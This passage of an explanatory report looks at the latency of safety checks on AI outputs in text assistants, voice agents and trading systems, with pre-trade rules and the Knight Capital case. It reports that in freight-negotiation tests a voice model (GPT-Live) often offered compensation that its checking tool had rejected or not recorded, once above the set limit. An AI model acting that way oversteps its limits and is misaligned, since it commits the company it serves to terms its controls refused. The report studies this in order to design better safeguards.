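Within days, Anthropic apologised and replaced these hidden safeguards with visible rerouting. In the apology, reproduced in Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because attackers can probe them. An attacker can learn from a notice which wording failed. Hidden safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, but Anthropic concluded that using them had been "the wrong tradeoff". A researcher who gets a poor answer without a notice may blame the prompt, or trust the answer because it seems to come from the best model.

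### Progress messages and the appearance of thought

A progress message shows the user what is happening during a wait, although it doesn't make the wait shorter. Miller compared silence in a conversation to a telephone line going dead, and noted that a simple reply can show that the system has received, accepted and interpreted the request and started work. Such a message might have reassured the participant who thought the internet had failed. Tan and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." increased trust and made the system seem more transparent.

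Messages are particularly useful when the delay varies. In the earlier staged-checking example, 98% of users waited 50 milliseconds and the rest waited about three seconds. For most users a message would just flicker, so the application should show one only when the slower check starts. Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that unexpected changes in speed can reduce users' confidence in a system they know well.

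The wording matters because people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. In the experiment, participants found slower answers more thoughtful even though the model had done no extra thinking. Tan told Washington Square News, New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". The paper suggests that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately delay the tools' answers, but says that users should be able to see or control the delay.

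Tan and colleagues give ethical arguments for and against delaying answers. A pause can give people time to reflect, and other research has found that modest delays reduce blind reliance on automated advice. But a pause that imitates effort can make people trust an answer more than they should, and novices may be more vulnerable to this than experts. Users can't tell how long the computation really took. Only five of the 140 people who commented on the delay said they had used the time productively, so the benefit to users seems small compared with the risk of misleading them.

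A gated application can truthfully tell users that they are waiting for a check. If it displays "Thinking" while a filter looks for offensive language, users may believe that the model is working harder on the facts. "Checked" can also mislead them, since the filter hasn't tested whether the answer is true. "Checking for unsafe content" or "Comparing this answer with our refund policy" would be more accurate, depending on the check. The application should release the text as soon as it passes.

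## Voice assistants

A text assistant can display "Checking for unsafe content", and the people in Tan and colleagues' experiment put up with waits of 20 seconds. A phone caller sees no such message and hears only silence. A voice assistant also has less time for a check, because people expect quick replies in conversation, and recognising and producing speech takes most of the time available.

### How quickly people answer each other

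Stivers and colleagues timed the gap between yes-or-no questions and their answers in recorded conversations in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, and averages for individual languages ranged from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Other researchers have found shorter and longer gaps. *Human turn-taking development* cites an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages, and *Expanded transition spaces* cites 750 milliseconds between questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language.

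People can answer quickly in conversation only because they prepare while they are still listening. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* puts the time needed to find a word and prepare to say it at over 600 milliseconds, and preparing a whole sentence takes well over a second. An assistant that starts on its answer only after the question ends doesn't have this head start.

### A delay budget for speech

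Many voice assistants are cascades, in which one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply and another program reads it aloud. The system must also decide when the user has finished speaking. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives typical times for these stages and a target of about one second in total.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the user's turn and recognising the words | 150 to 300 ms |
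| Language model's first token | About 500 ms |
| First sound from the speech synthesiser | 100 to 200 ms |
| Total | 750 to 1,000 ms |
| Left for a check within one second | 0 to 250 ms |

The check also has to wait for some text to examine. At 40 tokens per second, a model needs another 225 milliseconds after its first token to complete a ten-token opening. A check as fast as SentGuard's adds 36 milliseconds, for a total of 261 milliseconds, which is slightly more than the budget allows at best. A two-second check would take twice the entire budget.

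Some cascades respond within a second. In *Voice-Light* (2026), the median time from the end of the user's speech to the first audio leaving the server was 758 milliseconds, though the slowest of 36 replies took 1,652. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports 755 milliseconds for its cascade, but the language model's first token alone took from 278 to 784. There may therefore be time for a check within one second on a fast reply but not on the next one. ChatGPT's voice mode took 1.37 seconds on average to respond when *TASTE2* (2026) timed the phone app in March 2026.

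The listener's wait can be much longer. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) compared three agents that negotiated freight prices. A program played a trucker's recorded lines to each agent in 77 calls and timed the replies from the trucker's side. Two agents were cascades running on the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that produces sound directly and can listen while it speaks.

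The median wait was 2.6 seconds with Pipecat, 3.1 with LiveKit and 2.4 with GPT-Live. Pipecat's built-in timer understated the wait by 9% and LiveKit's by 22%, mainly because they left out the audio's travel time. GPT-Live's timestamps showed a median of 0.8 seconds. A developer who relied on these internal figures would overestimate the time available for a check, by about 1.6 seconds in GPT-Live's case.

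Many of these replies already included a check. The agents had instructions to submit each price to a tool before saying it, and the tool returned only "accepted" or "rejected". Replies that used this or another tool took roughly one second longer than replies that used no tool.

### How long listeners will wait

Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, tested longer delays on 54 people in virtual reality. Each participant talked to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds and filled the wait in one of three ways:

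- They stood still and said nothing.
- A loading icon turned above their heads while a processing sound played.
- They made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see..."

Each participant experienced every combination of delay and filler once. Without a filler, participants rated the characters as slower at each longer delay. They also found characters that took 6.5 seconds to reply less engaging and less competent than those that took 1.5 seconds, felt more uncomfortable with them, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite.

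The spoken fillers made the 4-second and 6.5-second waits seem shorter, but they didn't significantly improve any of the other ratings. The loading icon had no significant effect on any rating. For future applications, 35 participants ranked the spoken filler and gesture first, 12 the icon and sound, and seven no filler.

Maslych and colleagues recommend keeping delays under four seconds. With only three delays tested, the point at which the experience starts to suffer could lie somewhat lower or higher. The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of 22, and could see the character they were waiting for. Taking four seconds as a rough limit, the three freight agents would have this much time left for a check:

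| Agent | Median wait | Left before 4 s | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 2.62 s | 1.38 s | 4.55 s |
| LiveKit | 3.09 s | 0.91 s | 4.63 s |
| GPT-Live | 2.44 s | 1.56 s | 4.81 s |

A typical reply would easily leave time for a small classifier, but not for a two-second check. The slowest 5% of replies already take more than four seconds before any further check.

### Correcting speech that someone has heard

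A release-first check avoids the wait, but if the reply fails the check, the assistant can only stop and correct itself aloud. If it says "take two tablets" and then "sorry, take one", the listener has heard both numbers and has no text to look back at. On a screen, the right dose could replace the wrong one. The spoken correction also takes time, during which the listener may hang up or start to act on the wrong one.

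If an assistant speaks 150 words a minute, the user hears five words during a two-second check, which is enough for a name or a dose. However, the application may receive audio faster than it plays it. If a failing verdict arrives before the words have played, the application can discard them. An example program from Pydantic, which makes developer tools, clears unheard audio when a user interrupts and reports how much the user heard, so that the provider can shorten the transcript to match. An application could do the same after a failed check.

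Popoca Moran and colleagues recorded a call in which the trucker asked for 18,000 pesos and the Pipecat agent began to raise its offer. The test program said "Ok" over the agent's first few words, as a listener might to show attention. The agent stopped and registered a deal at 16,500. Its conversation log contained the whole planned message, including a final question asking whether the trucker agreed, followed by "Ok", although the trucker had never heard the question. A check that relied on this log would probably have approved the deal.

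OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during a conversation and can act after speech has started. If a check detects potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI's developer toolkit also lets a failed check interrupt a spoken reply. In its sample code, the check fails if the reply contains the word "password", but the user may already have heard the word, and perhaps the password itself, by the time the check fails.

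### Why sentence checks are harder with sound

A cascaded voice assistant generates the text of a reply before the audio, so it can hold each sentence until the checker approves it, as in Yu and colleagues' design. A model that generates audio directly produces no commas or full stops that the checker could use to divide the reply.

A pause is an unreliable sign that a voice assistant has finished its reply. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that GPT-Live stopped on its own while nobody else was talking in 13 of 29 tests, typically for over a second. In their main experiment, their program treated two seconds of silence as the end of a reply, and it talked over GPT-Live 22 times when the model had only paused. A checker that relied on silence could likewise judge half a sentence as if it were complete.

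The checker can read a transcript instead of the audio. GPT-Live supplies the text of its replies, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A checker that judges partial text, such as the one in *Predict, Don't React*, doesn't need sentence boundaries. But the application can hold back unsafe words only if the text arrives and the check finishes before the matching audio plays. Checks on the user's speech can also run late. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns that the user's transcript may arrive after the model has started to answer.

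Transcripts can also be less accurate for important details such as prices. In the freight calls, Pipecat's speech recogniser had an error rate of 6% for all words but 13% for amounts of money. It often transcribed "eighteen thousand five hundred" as "eighteen thousand". If a checker used similar software to transcribe the assistant's speech, it might approve a price that the assistant hadn't said.

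Even a perfect transcript leaves out the sound of the voice. An assistant could read a harmless sentence in an imitation of a real person's voice, and a check of the transcript would miss the imitation. *AudioGuard* (2026) therefore checks the words and the sound separately. The sound checks include features of the voice and harmful noises.

### Checking the text before speaking it

A cascade can avoid most of these problems by finishing the check before synthesising speech. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends a cascade for customer support and for work that needs many approvals, and describes generating speech only once the system has an approved answer.

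The delay falls mainly on the first sentence. Suppose each sentence has 12 words, or about 16 tokens, and each check takes two seconds. At 40 tokens per second, the model writes a sentence in 0.4 seconds. Writing and checking the first sentence adds 2.4 seconds to the earlier budget of 0.75 to 1 second, so the user waits about 3.2 to 3.4 seconds before hearing anything.

The assistant then takes 4.8 seconds to say the first sentence, which is more than enough time to check the second. A single checker can keep up for the rest of the reply, so the user notices no further delay. This works because the model writes about 12 times faster than the assistant speaks.

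The opening remains a problem in slower systems. Adding two seconds to Pipecat's median wait would bring it to 4.6 seconds. As with text, a faster check for the opening would help, or the application could say something else while the check runs.

### Speaking during the wait

"Let me check that for you" takes about 2.4 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, long enough to cover a two-second check. The developer can approve the phrase in advance, so the system doesn't need to check it.

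*Phase-Based Latency Mitigation in LLM-Driven VR Agents* (Kühlem, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 35 people talked to a character that gave feedback while they spoke, while they waited for its reply, at both times or not at all. Feedback during the wait consistently made the delay seem shorter. Feedback only while they spoke had a weaker effect and partly distracted them. Neither kind changed how they judged the character's social qualities.

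For longer waits, an assistant can report what it has done so far. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, tested this with 45 employees of a car company in a mock-up of a car. Participants gave an assistant route-planning tasks that took 26 or 45 seconds. One version made a click, displayed "I am planning..." and then said nothing for 18 or 33 seconds. The other gave updates aloud and on the car's display about every five seconds, such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts".

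| Task length | Perceived speed without updates (out of 7) | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| 26 s | 4.10 | 5.19 |
| 45 s | 3.62 | 4.97 |

The updates also raised trust by about 0.3 points out of 7 (p = 0.042) and slightly reduced frustration. People benefited whether or not they were steering a simulated car. In interviews, many said an assistant could talk less once it had proved reliable, but should give more detail when a task was new or a mistake would have serious consequences.

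The study didn't include simple fillers, so it can't show whether the content of the updates mattered or only the sound of a voice. The replies were also scripted, whereas each update from a real assistant is a new output that could be false or reveal something private. The assistant would need to check "I have found the address" before saying it, but it could always safely say "one moment".

An assistant should also start the check before it starts the filler. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which tests voice agents that use tools, found that Ultravox used a filler 88% of the time. Ultravox spoke after 3.9 seconds but didn't call a tool until 6.0. It took 8.4 seconds to complete the task, while Gemini Live 3.1 took 4.3. Ultravox's fillers also frequently overlapped with the user's speech.

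Letting the model choose its own words during the wait is riskier. In the freight calls, 121 of GPT-Live's replies required a tool to check a price or another form of compensation, and in 79 of them the model started talking before the result arrived. Sometimes it said only "let me check". But in 61 of its 77 calls it offered compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 calls for Pipecat and 20 for LiveKit. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, although the limit was 21,000 and the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. Speaking before the result arrives is low-risk only if the words don't commit the company to anything, for example if the model repeats the caller's question.

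### Reasoning while talking

Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, far longer than a filler can cover. AsyncReasoning, the method in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, lets an existing model reason privately while it writes its spoken answer. Each stream of text can draw on the other. After every paragraph of reasoning, or after 20 tokens, the software prompts the model to judge whether it has reasoned enough to write the next part of the answer. If "no" is more likely than "yes", the spoken reply pauses while the reasoning continues.

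Time to first token excludes pauses later in the answer, but the researchers' measure of total silence includes them. On a set of competition mathematics problems, AsyncReasoning cut Qwen3-32B's time to first token from 1,914 seconds to 5.4, but total silence was still 486 seconds. Accuracy fell from 53% to 49%, compared with 20% without reasoning.

The private reasoning can also serve as a safety check. The researchers sent the model 200 harmful requests and counted how often it gave usable harmful instructions. In two of the setups, they told it to consider safety before answering.

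| Setup | Harmful answers | Median time to first token | Median total silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 6.5% | 0.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Reasoning first | 12.5% | 41.3 s | 61.1 s |
| Reasoning first, with safety instructions | 0% | 32.3 s | 45.3 s |
| AsyncReasoning, with safety instructions | 0.5% | 22.2 s | 35.0 s |

AsyncReasoning with safety instructions was almost as safe as finishing the reasoning first, and it reduced the silence by about ten seconds. But it still took 22 seconds to produce the first word, more than five times the four-second limit Maslych and colleagues suggested. Harmless requests might get faster answers, since the model has less reason to pause, but the AsyncReasoning researchers didn't report the delay for harmless requests under the safety instructions. They suggest that a voice assistant could say "Hmm, let me think about it..." during a pause, though they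 didn't test this.

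## Trading: checks that must finish before an order is sent

A market keeps moving while a trading program waits for a check, so the price that justified an order may be gone by the time the order arrives. The shorter the opportunity, the more this delay matters. Users of voice assistants, by contrast, will often wait several seconds, especially if the assistant says something in the meantime.

### Time scales and language models

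The fastest traders are market makers and arbitrageurs. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and the difference is called the spread. An arbitrageur looks for the same asset, or two closely related ones, at different prices, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. Both have to react before their competitors. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a review of 15 trading systems built on language models, puts the typical latency of such high-frequency trading at under 0.1 milliseconds.

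Language models can't decide that quickly. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that even lightweight ones take hundreds of milliseconds. High-frequency systems instead use fixed rules, precomputed decision tables, or neural networks that often have fewer than 100,000 parameters. A language model can help with the analysis behind those rules, but it can't be one of the steps an order goes through on its way to the market.

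Execution algorithms have a little more time. They split a large order into many small ones and choose when to send each one and at what price. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* gives a typical latency of under 100 milliseconds for algorithmic trading and about one second for intraday trading. A small language model might answer within a second, but that would leave little time to check the answer.

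Trading on news takes seconds to minutes. GlobalCapital's *AI adoption soars as capital markets push to automate* reports an International Monetary Fund study of how markets react to the long, complex minutes of US Federal Reserve meetings. The study found that the reaction in the first 45 seconds has predicted the eventual reaction better since language models arrived. Traders may now be using models to read the minutes, though other changes in the markets could also explain the result. Asset managers also use language models to analyse news. *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM* (Lipsky, 2026) describes a system that scores the forward-looking parts of news stories.

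Portfolio decisions, made over hours or days, suit language models best. In *LiveMACE* (2026), agents trade cryptocurrencies and US shares with pretend money at live prices and decide every four hours. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and calls its agent every five minutes. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 reviewed systems, takes more than four minutes per decision, so a two-second check would add less than 1% to that time.

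| Kind of trading | Time for a decision | Role for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Market making and arbitrage | Microseconds | Analysis in advance only |
| Execution algorithms | Milliseconds to seconds | Perhaps the overall plan, but not most individual orders |
| News trading | Seconds to minutes | Reading and scoring the news |
| Portfolio decisions | Hours or days | Research, and sometimes the decision itself |

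The decision intervals come from research systems, because firms rarely publish their own. Official reports are more general. The financial markets standards body FMSB (2026) reports that many firms automate most of their trading decisions and are now adding AI. A survey by the French regulator AMF (2026) found that financial institutions mainly use ready-made AI tools from outside providers.

### What a delay costs

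While an order waits, the price can move and a faster trader can trade first. In *The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading*, Moallemi and Sağlam (2013) estimated how much the price movement costs someone selling a share.

An impatient seller accepts the bid, the best price that any buyer currently offers. A patient seller posts an offer one spread above the bid and waits for a buyer in a hurry. Without a delay, the seller can adjust the offer whenever the bid moves. With a delay, the bid may fall while the new offer is on its way, which leaves the offer too high for anyone to accept. The seller therefore asks for slightly less than the full spread, as a safety margin. For short delays, the cost is roughly this margin as a share of the spread:

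cost ≈ (σ√Δt / δ) × √ln(δ² / (2πσ²Δt))

Here Δt is the delay, δ is the spread and σ measures how much the price varies, so σ√Δt is the typical price move during the delay. The second factor is the number of typical moves the safety margin has to cover.

On 4 January 2010, Goldman Sachs shares cost about $170, with a spread of 5.8 cents and a typical daily move of $1.92. A US trading day has 23,400 seconds, so the typical move in half a second was 1.92 × √(0.5/23,400), or 0.89 cents, which is 15% of the spread. Multiplying by the second factor, 1.38, puts the cost of a half-second delay at about 21% of the spread. Moallemi and Sağlam put the cost of a 5-millisecond delay at about 5%. Cutting the delay from 500 milliseconds to 5 therefore reduces the cost only to about a quarter, and the first few milliseconds of delay cost the most per millisecond.

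For a typical liquid US share with a one-cent spread, they estimated that cutting the delay from half a second to under a millisecond would save 0.15 to 0.25 cents per share. That saving would matter to a hedge fund that paid 0.07 cents in commission, but not to a small investor who paid a broker up to 10 cents per share.

#### Races between traders

Moallemi and Sağlam's formula leaves out competition for the same trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured that competition using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. The messages include failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data omit, so the researchers could identify the losers of each race as well as the winner.

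Suppose news raises the value of a share from £10.00 to £10.02 while a market maker is still offering to sell at £10.00. Faster traders race to buy at this stale price before the market maker can cancel the offer. The most common margin between the winner of such a race and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at around $5 billion a year worldwide.

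#### A two-second check at two horizons

Suppose a trader in those Goldman Sachs shares adds a two-second check to every instruction. The formula doesn't work for a delay this long (for this share, the estimated cost wrongly starts to fall after about 1.25 seconds). A better guide is the typical price move over two seconds, which is $1.92 × √(2/23,400), or about 1.8 cents.

The spread is roughly the most a market maker can earn by buying and then selling one share, and 1.8 cents is 31% of it. The actual loss could be larger, because the check would also delay cancellations, and faster traders take stale offers when the price has moved against the market maker. The market maker would lose practically every race to cancel first, since a two-second delay is 200,000 to 400,000 times the usual winning margin.

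A fund that expects the share to rise 1% by tomorrow hopes to gain $1.70 per share. The typical move during the check, 1.8 cents, is about 1% of that gain, and it is as likely to help the fund as hurt it unless other traders are buying on the same news. On 1,000 shares, that move is worth $18, compared with $1,920 for the typical move over a whole day. Even if the fund lost the full $18 every time, the check would save money if it prevented one loss of $1,920 in every 100 orders.

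### Speed against accuracy

A firm could make time for a check by using a faster model, but faster models tend to make worse decisions. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off in HFTBench, a simulated market that replayed second-by-second prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Each agent received $10,000 and had to decide whether to trade whenever the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeded 2%. The simulation ranked the agents by response time and gave the faster ones better prices.

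The agents used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. To speed up a model, the researchers stored its numbers with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. Their own method uses 4 bits in the layers that tolerate rounding best and 8 bits in the others.

| Model | Response time | Return over the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.14% |
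| 14 billion, 20% of layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14 billion, 40% of layers at 4 bits | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 14 billion, 60% of layers at 4 bits | 558 ms | 0.00% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.94% |

The larger model earned more as it got faster, until rounding errors ruined its decisions. The smaller model lost money at both speeds, and more at the faster one.

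The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of delay, because storing a model in 8 bits usually changes its answers very little. The extra 501 milliseconds lowered the return by about 6 percentage points. If the loss grew in proportion to the delay, a two-second check would lower it by about 24 points, which is the 8-bit model's entire return. But Kang and colleagues built the reward for speed into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how large that reward is in a real market. It also covers only two shares on one day, and traders can't realistically expect to make 26% in a day. Even the best agent's response time was about 7,000 times the 0.1 milliseconds typical of high-frequency trading.

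*StreamDecisionBench* (2026), which tests decisions about changing streams of text, also found that speed helps only if the model stays accurate. Turning off reasoning made two models, Terra and Luna, about a second faster. Terra's accuracy without time pressure was still 81.9%, and its overall score, which accounts for delays, rose to 55.5%. Luna's accuracy fell by 46.4 points, and its overall score dropped to 30.9%.

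The trading agent in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) looks up similar past situations before it decides. When it compared market indicators as lists of numbers instead of comparing text, each lookup took 0.006 seconds instead of about 3.1, and its accuracy in predicting price direction was 2 to 11 percentage points higher.

### How pre-trade checks work

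A pre-trade check is a control that software applies to an order before it reaches the market. Suppose an agent wants to buy 500 shares at $171 each, and the last trade was at $170. With some invented limits, the firm's software could proceed as follows:

1. **Permission:** The software looks up whether this trader and account may trade the share.
2. **Price:** The firm allows prices within 5% of the last trade, a range known as a price collar. Here it runs from $161.50 to $178.50, so the order passes.
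3. **Size:** The limits are 1,000 shares and $250,000 per order. The order is for 500 shares and $85,500, so it passes.
4. **Total financial exposure:** The account may have up to $1 million at risk in its holdings and open orders, and it already has $900,000. The new order would bring this to $985,500, so it passes.
5. **Repetition:** The software counts recent orders and looks for duplicates. It finds no problem, sends the order and immediately updates its totals.

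If the agent sends the same order again by mistake, the price and size are still acceptable, but the total would reach $1,071,000, so the software rejects the order. The duplicate check might also catch it.

Each step is a lookup, an addition or a comparison with a preset limit. The software keeps running totals, so it doesn't need to reread the day's orders. A modern processor can do billions of such simple operations per second. The US and EU rules described below don't set a maximum time for the checks, but a high-frequency trader's orders must pass the checks too. If the trader's total response time is under 0.1 milliseconds, the checks must fit within it. A two-second check would take at least 20,000 times as long as that entire response.

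Splitting an order can get around a size limit. If an execution algorithm divides an order for 10,000 shares into 100 orders of 100, each one passes a limit of 1,000. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, therefore expects firms to apply the limits to the original order as well. Firms should also keep a running total of the small orders, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and buys too much.

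ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can still proceed, for example by re-entering the order. Soft blocks therefore rely on the trader to think about the warning. If an AI agent could clear a soft block by resubmitting its order, the warning might have no effect, so a firm would need to send the warning to a person or rely on hard blocks.

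### What the US and EU rules require

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, or give their customers direct access to one. In the EU, Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in the chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, covers investment firms that use algorithmic trading. The table compares the US text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) with Article 15.

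| Control | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Block or cancel orders outside a price collar |
| Size | Reject orders above an appropriate size | Set separate maximums for value and volume |
| Total financial exposure | Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for the customer or broker | Set market and credit risk limits, and block orders that threaten the firm's own limits |
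| Repetition | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Limit the number of messages and of repeated executions |
| Permission | Block restricted securities and unauthorised people | Block traders who lack permission for the instrument |

The US rule sets no numerical limits but requires controls that are "reasonably designed" for their purpose. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

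Article 15 requires a trading system to switch off if a strategy repeats itself more than a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The article also lets a firm submit a blocked order, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading cover many uses of language models. According to ESMA, a firm is trading algorithmically if a computer sets the timing, price, quantity or any similar detail of an order, even if a person approves every order. Using a model only to alert a trader to an opportunity doesn't count, unless the trader then uses an algorithm to execute the order. A firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm it gets from an outside provider.

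Exchanges run their own checks on price, volume and value, as Wiener Börse's *Pre trade controls* describes, but ESMA says firms shouldn't rely on these alone.

Under both rules, firms choose most of the limits themselves, so software that works perfectly can still let a bad order through. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists common failings such as setting limits that make no sense for the broker's business and exempting certain types of order from the price checks. After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed European firms' checks in 2024. They found that most firms had integrated the checks into their trading, but that firms did not always run them robustly.

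### Errors that fast checks catch and miss

Pre-trade checks are good at catching errors that are visible in the order itself. If the agent in the earlier example asks for 50,000 shares instead of 500, the size limit stops the order. If it offers $1,710 instead of $171, the price collar stops it. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, it soon reaches the limit on repeated orders.

But suppose the agent reads that a company has won a large contract, confuses it with another company that has a similar name, and orders 500 of the wrong company's shares at $171. The order looks the same as one based on a correct reading, so it passes every check. The same would happen if the agent mistook a fall in profits for a rise and bought shares instead of selling them.

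To catch such a mistake, a check has to compare the agent's reasons with the original news story or other evidence. This can take several seconds, like the citation checks described earlier. That delay is fine for a fund that makes one decision a day, but too long for somebody trying to trade in the first few seconds after an announcement.

The limit on total financial exposure still restricts the damage. In the example, the account is $100,000 below its limit, so the agent can't put more than that into new shares, however many times it tries to buy them because of the wrong story. If the price then falls by 10%, the firm loses at most $10,000 on those purchases. A firm that sends orders before checking the agent's reasons can use such limits to decide in advance how much it is willing to lose before the slower check finishes.

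## Trading: monitoring, human review and correction after the decision

After an order passes the pre-trade checks, a firm can still watch how it trades, cancel any part that hasn't traded and investigate it the next day. In these later checks, the firm has more time to compare the order with other orders and records, but some of the trades it examines have already happened.

### How soon each check must report

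The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which requires price collars and size limits, also requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading live whenever they are sending orders. Under Article 16, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor the trading, and their software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it. In Britain, the FCA Handbook's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* sets the same five-second limit for exchanges and other trading venues.

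The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", and how soon that is depends on how quickly somebody reads and understands the alert. Article 12 of the EU regulation requires firms to have a kill switch, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their orders that haven't yet traded but doesn't affect completed trades.

Checks for market manipulation can take longer. For example, a trader might place large orders to buy a share, sell at the higher price this produces and then cancel the buy orders. Each order may look normal on its own, so the surveillance software has to replay the whole sequence. Staff then compare anything suspicious with the firm's other trading.

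| Check | Deadline | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Alert within 5 seconds | Cancel open orders and stop the algorithm |
| Comparing the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers | In real time, if they supply data in real time | Correct the records and adjust positions |
| Surveillance for manipulation | Alert by the start of the next trading day, or the end if the process is partly manual | Investigate and report to the regulator |
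| Human approval of a new or substantially changed algorithm | Before the firm starts using it | Reject or revise the change |

Compliance staff may not decide on an alert the day they receive it, even if it arrives the morning after the trade. In 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed the controls of ten algorithmic trading firms. Finance Magnates' *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope* reports that firms which hadn't invested in their surveillance systems sometimes had backlogs of alerts and overstretched compliance staff.

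### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software began placing millions of orders that no customer had asked for. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened:

1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them.
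2. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on.
3. The old function was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, and it never retested the function.
4. When orders with the signal reached the eighth server, the old function started and kept sending orders without counting.

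In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion short, meaning it owed shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

These figures show roughly how much an algorithm can do before a five-second alert. On average, Knight made about 7,400 trades every five seconds and added $12 million to its unwanted positions. Its final loss averaged about $850,000 per five seconds. At that rate, Knight would have lost under $1 million if an alert had automatically stopped the router after five seconds, but over $50 million if a person had needed another five minutes to respond. The real loss wouldn't have grown so evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

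Knight lacked several checks before the orders reached the market. Nobody reviewed the technician's installation, and no control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to any software that could block orders. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails about the fault, starting almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

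The checks after release failed too. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those servers as well.

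A limit on total financial exposure, like the one in the earlier pre-trade example, would have stopped the orders without anyone needing to understand the fault. Without that limit, Knight depended on people to diagnose a software error while it was losing about $10 million a minute.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup had more of the right checks than Knight did. On 2 May 2022, a trader at its London firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

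The trader checked the value before continuing, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which seemed right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

| What happened to the basket | Before or after release | Orders | Value |
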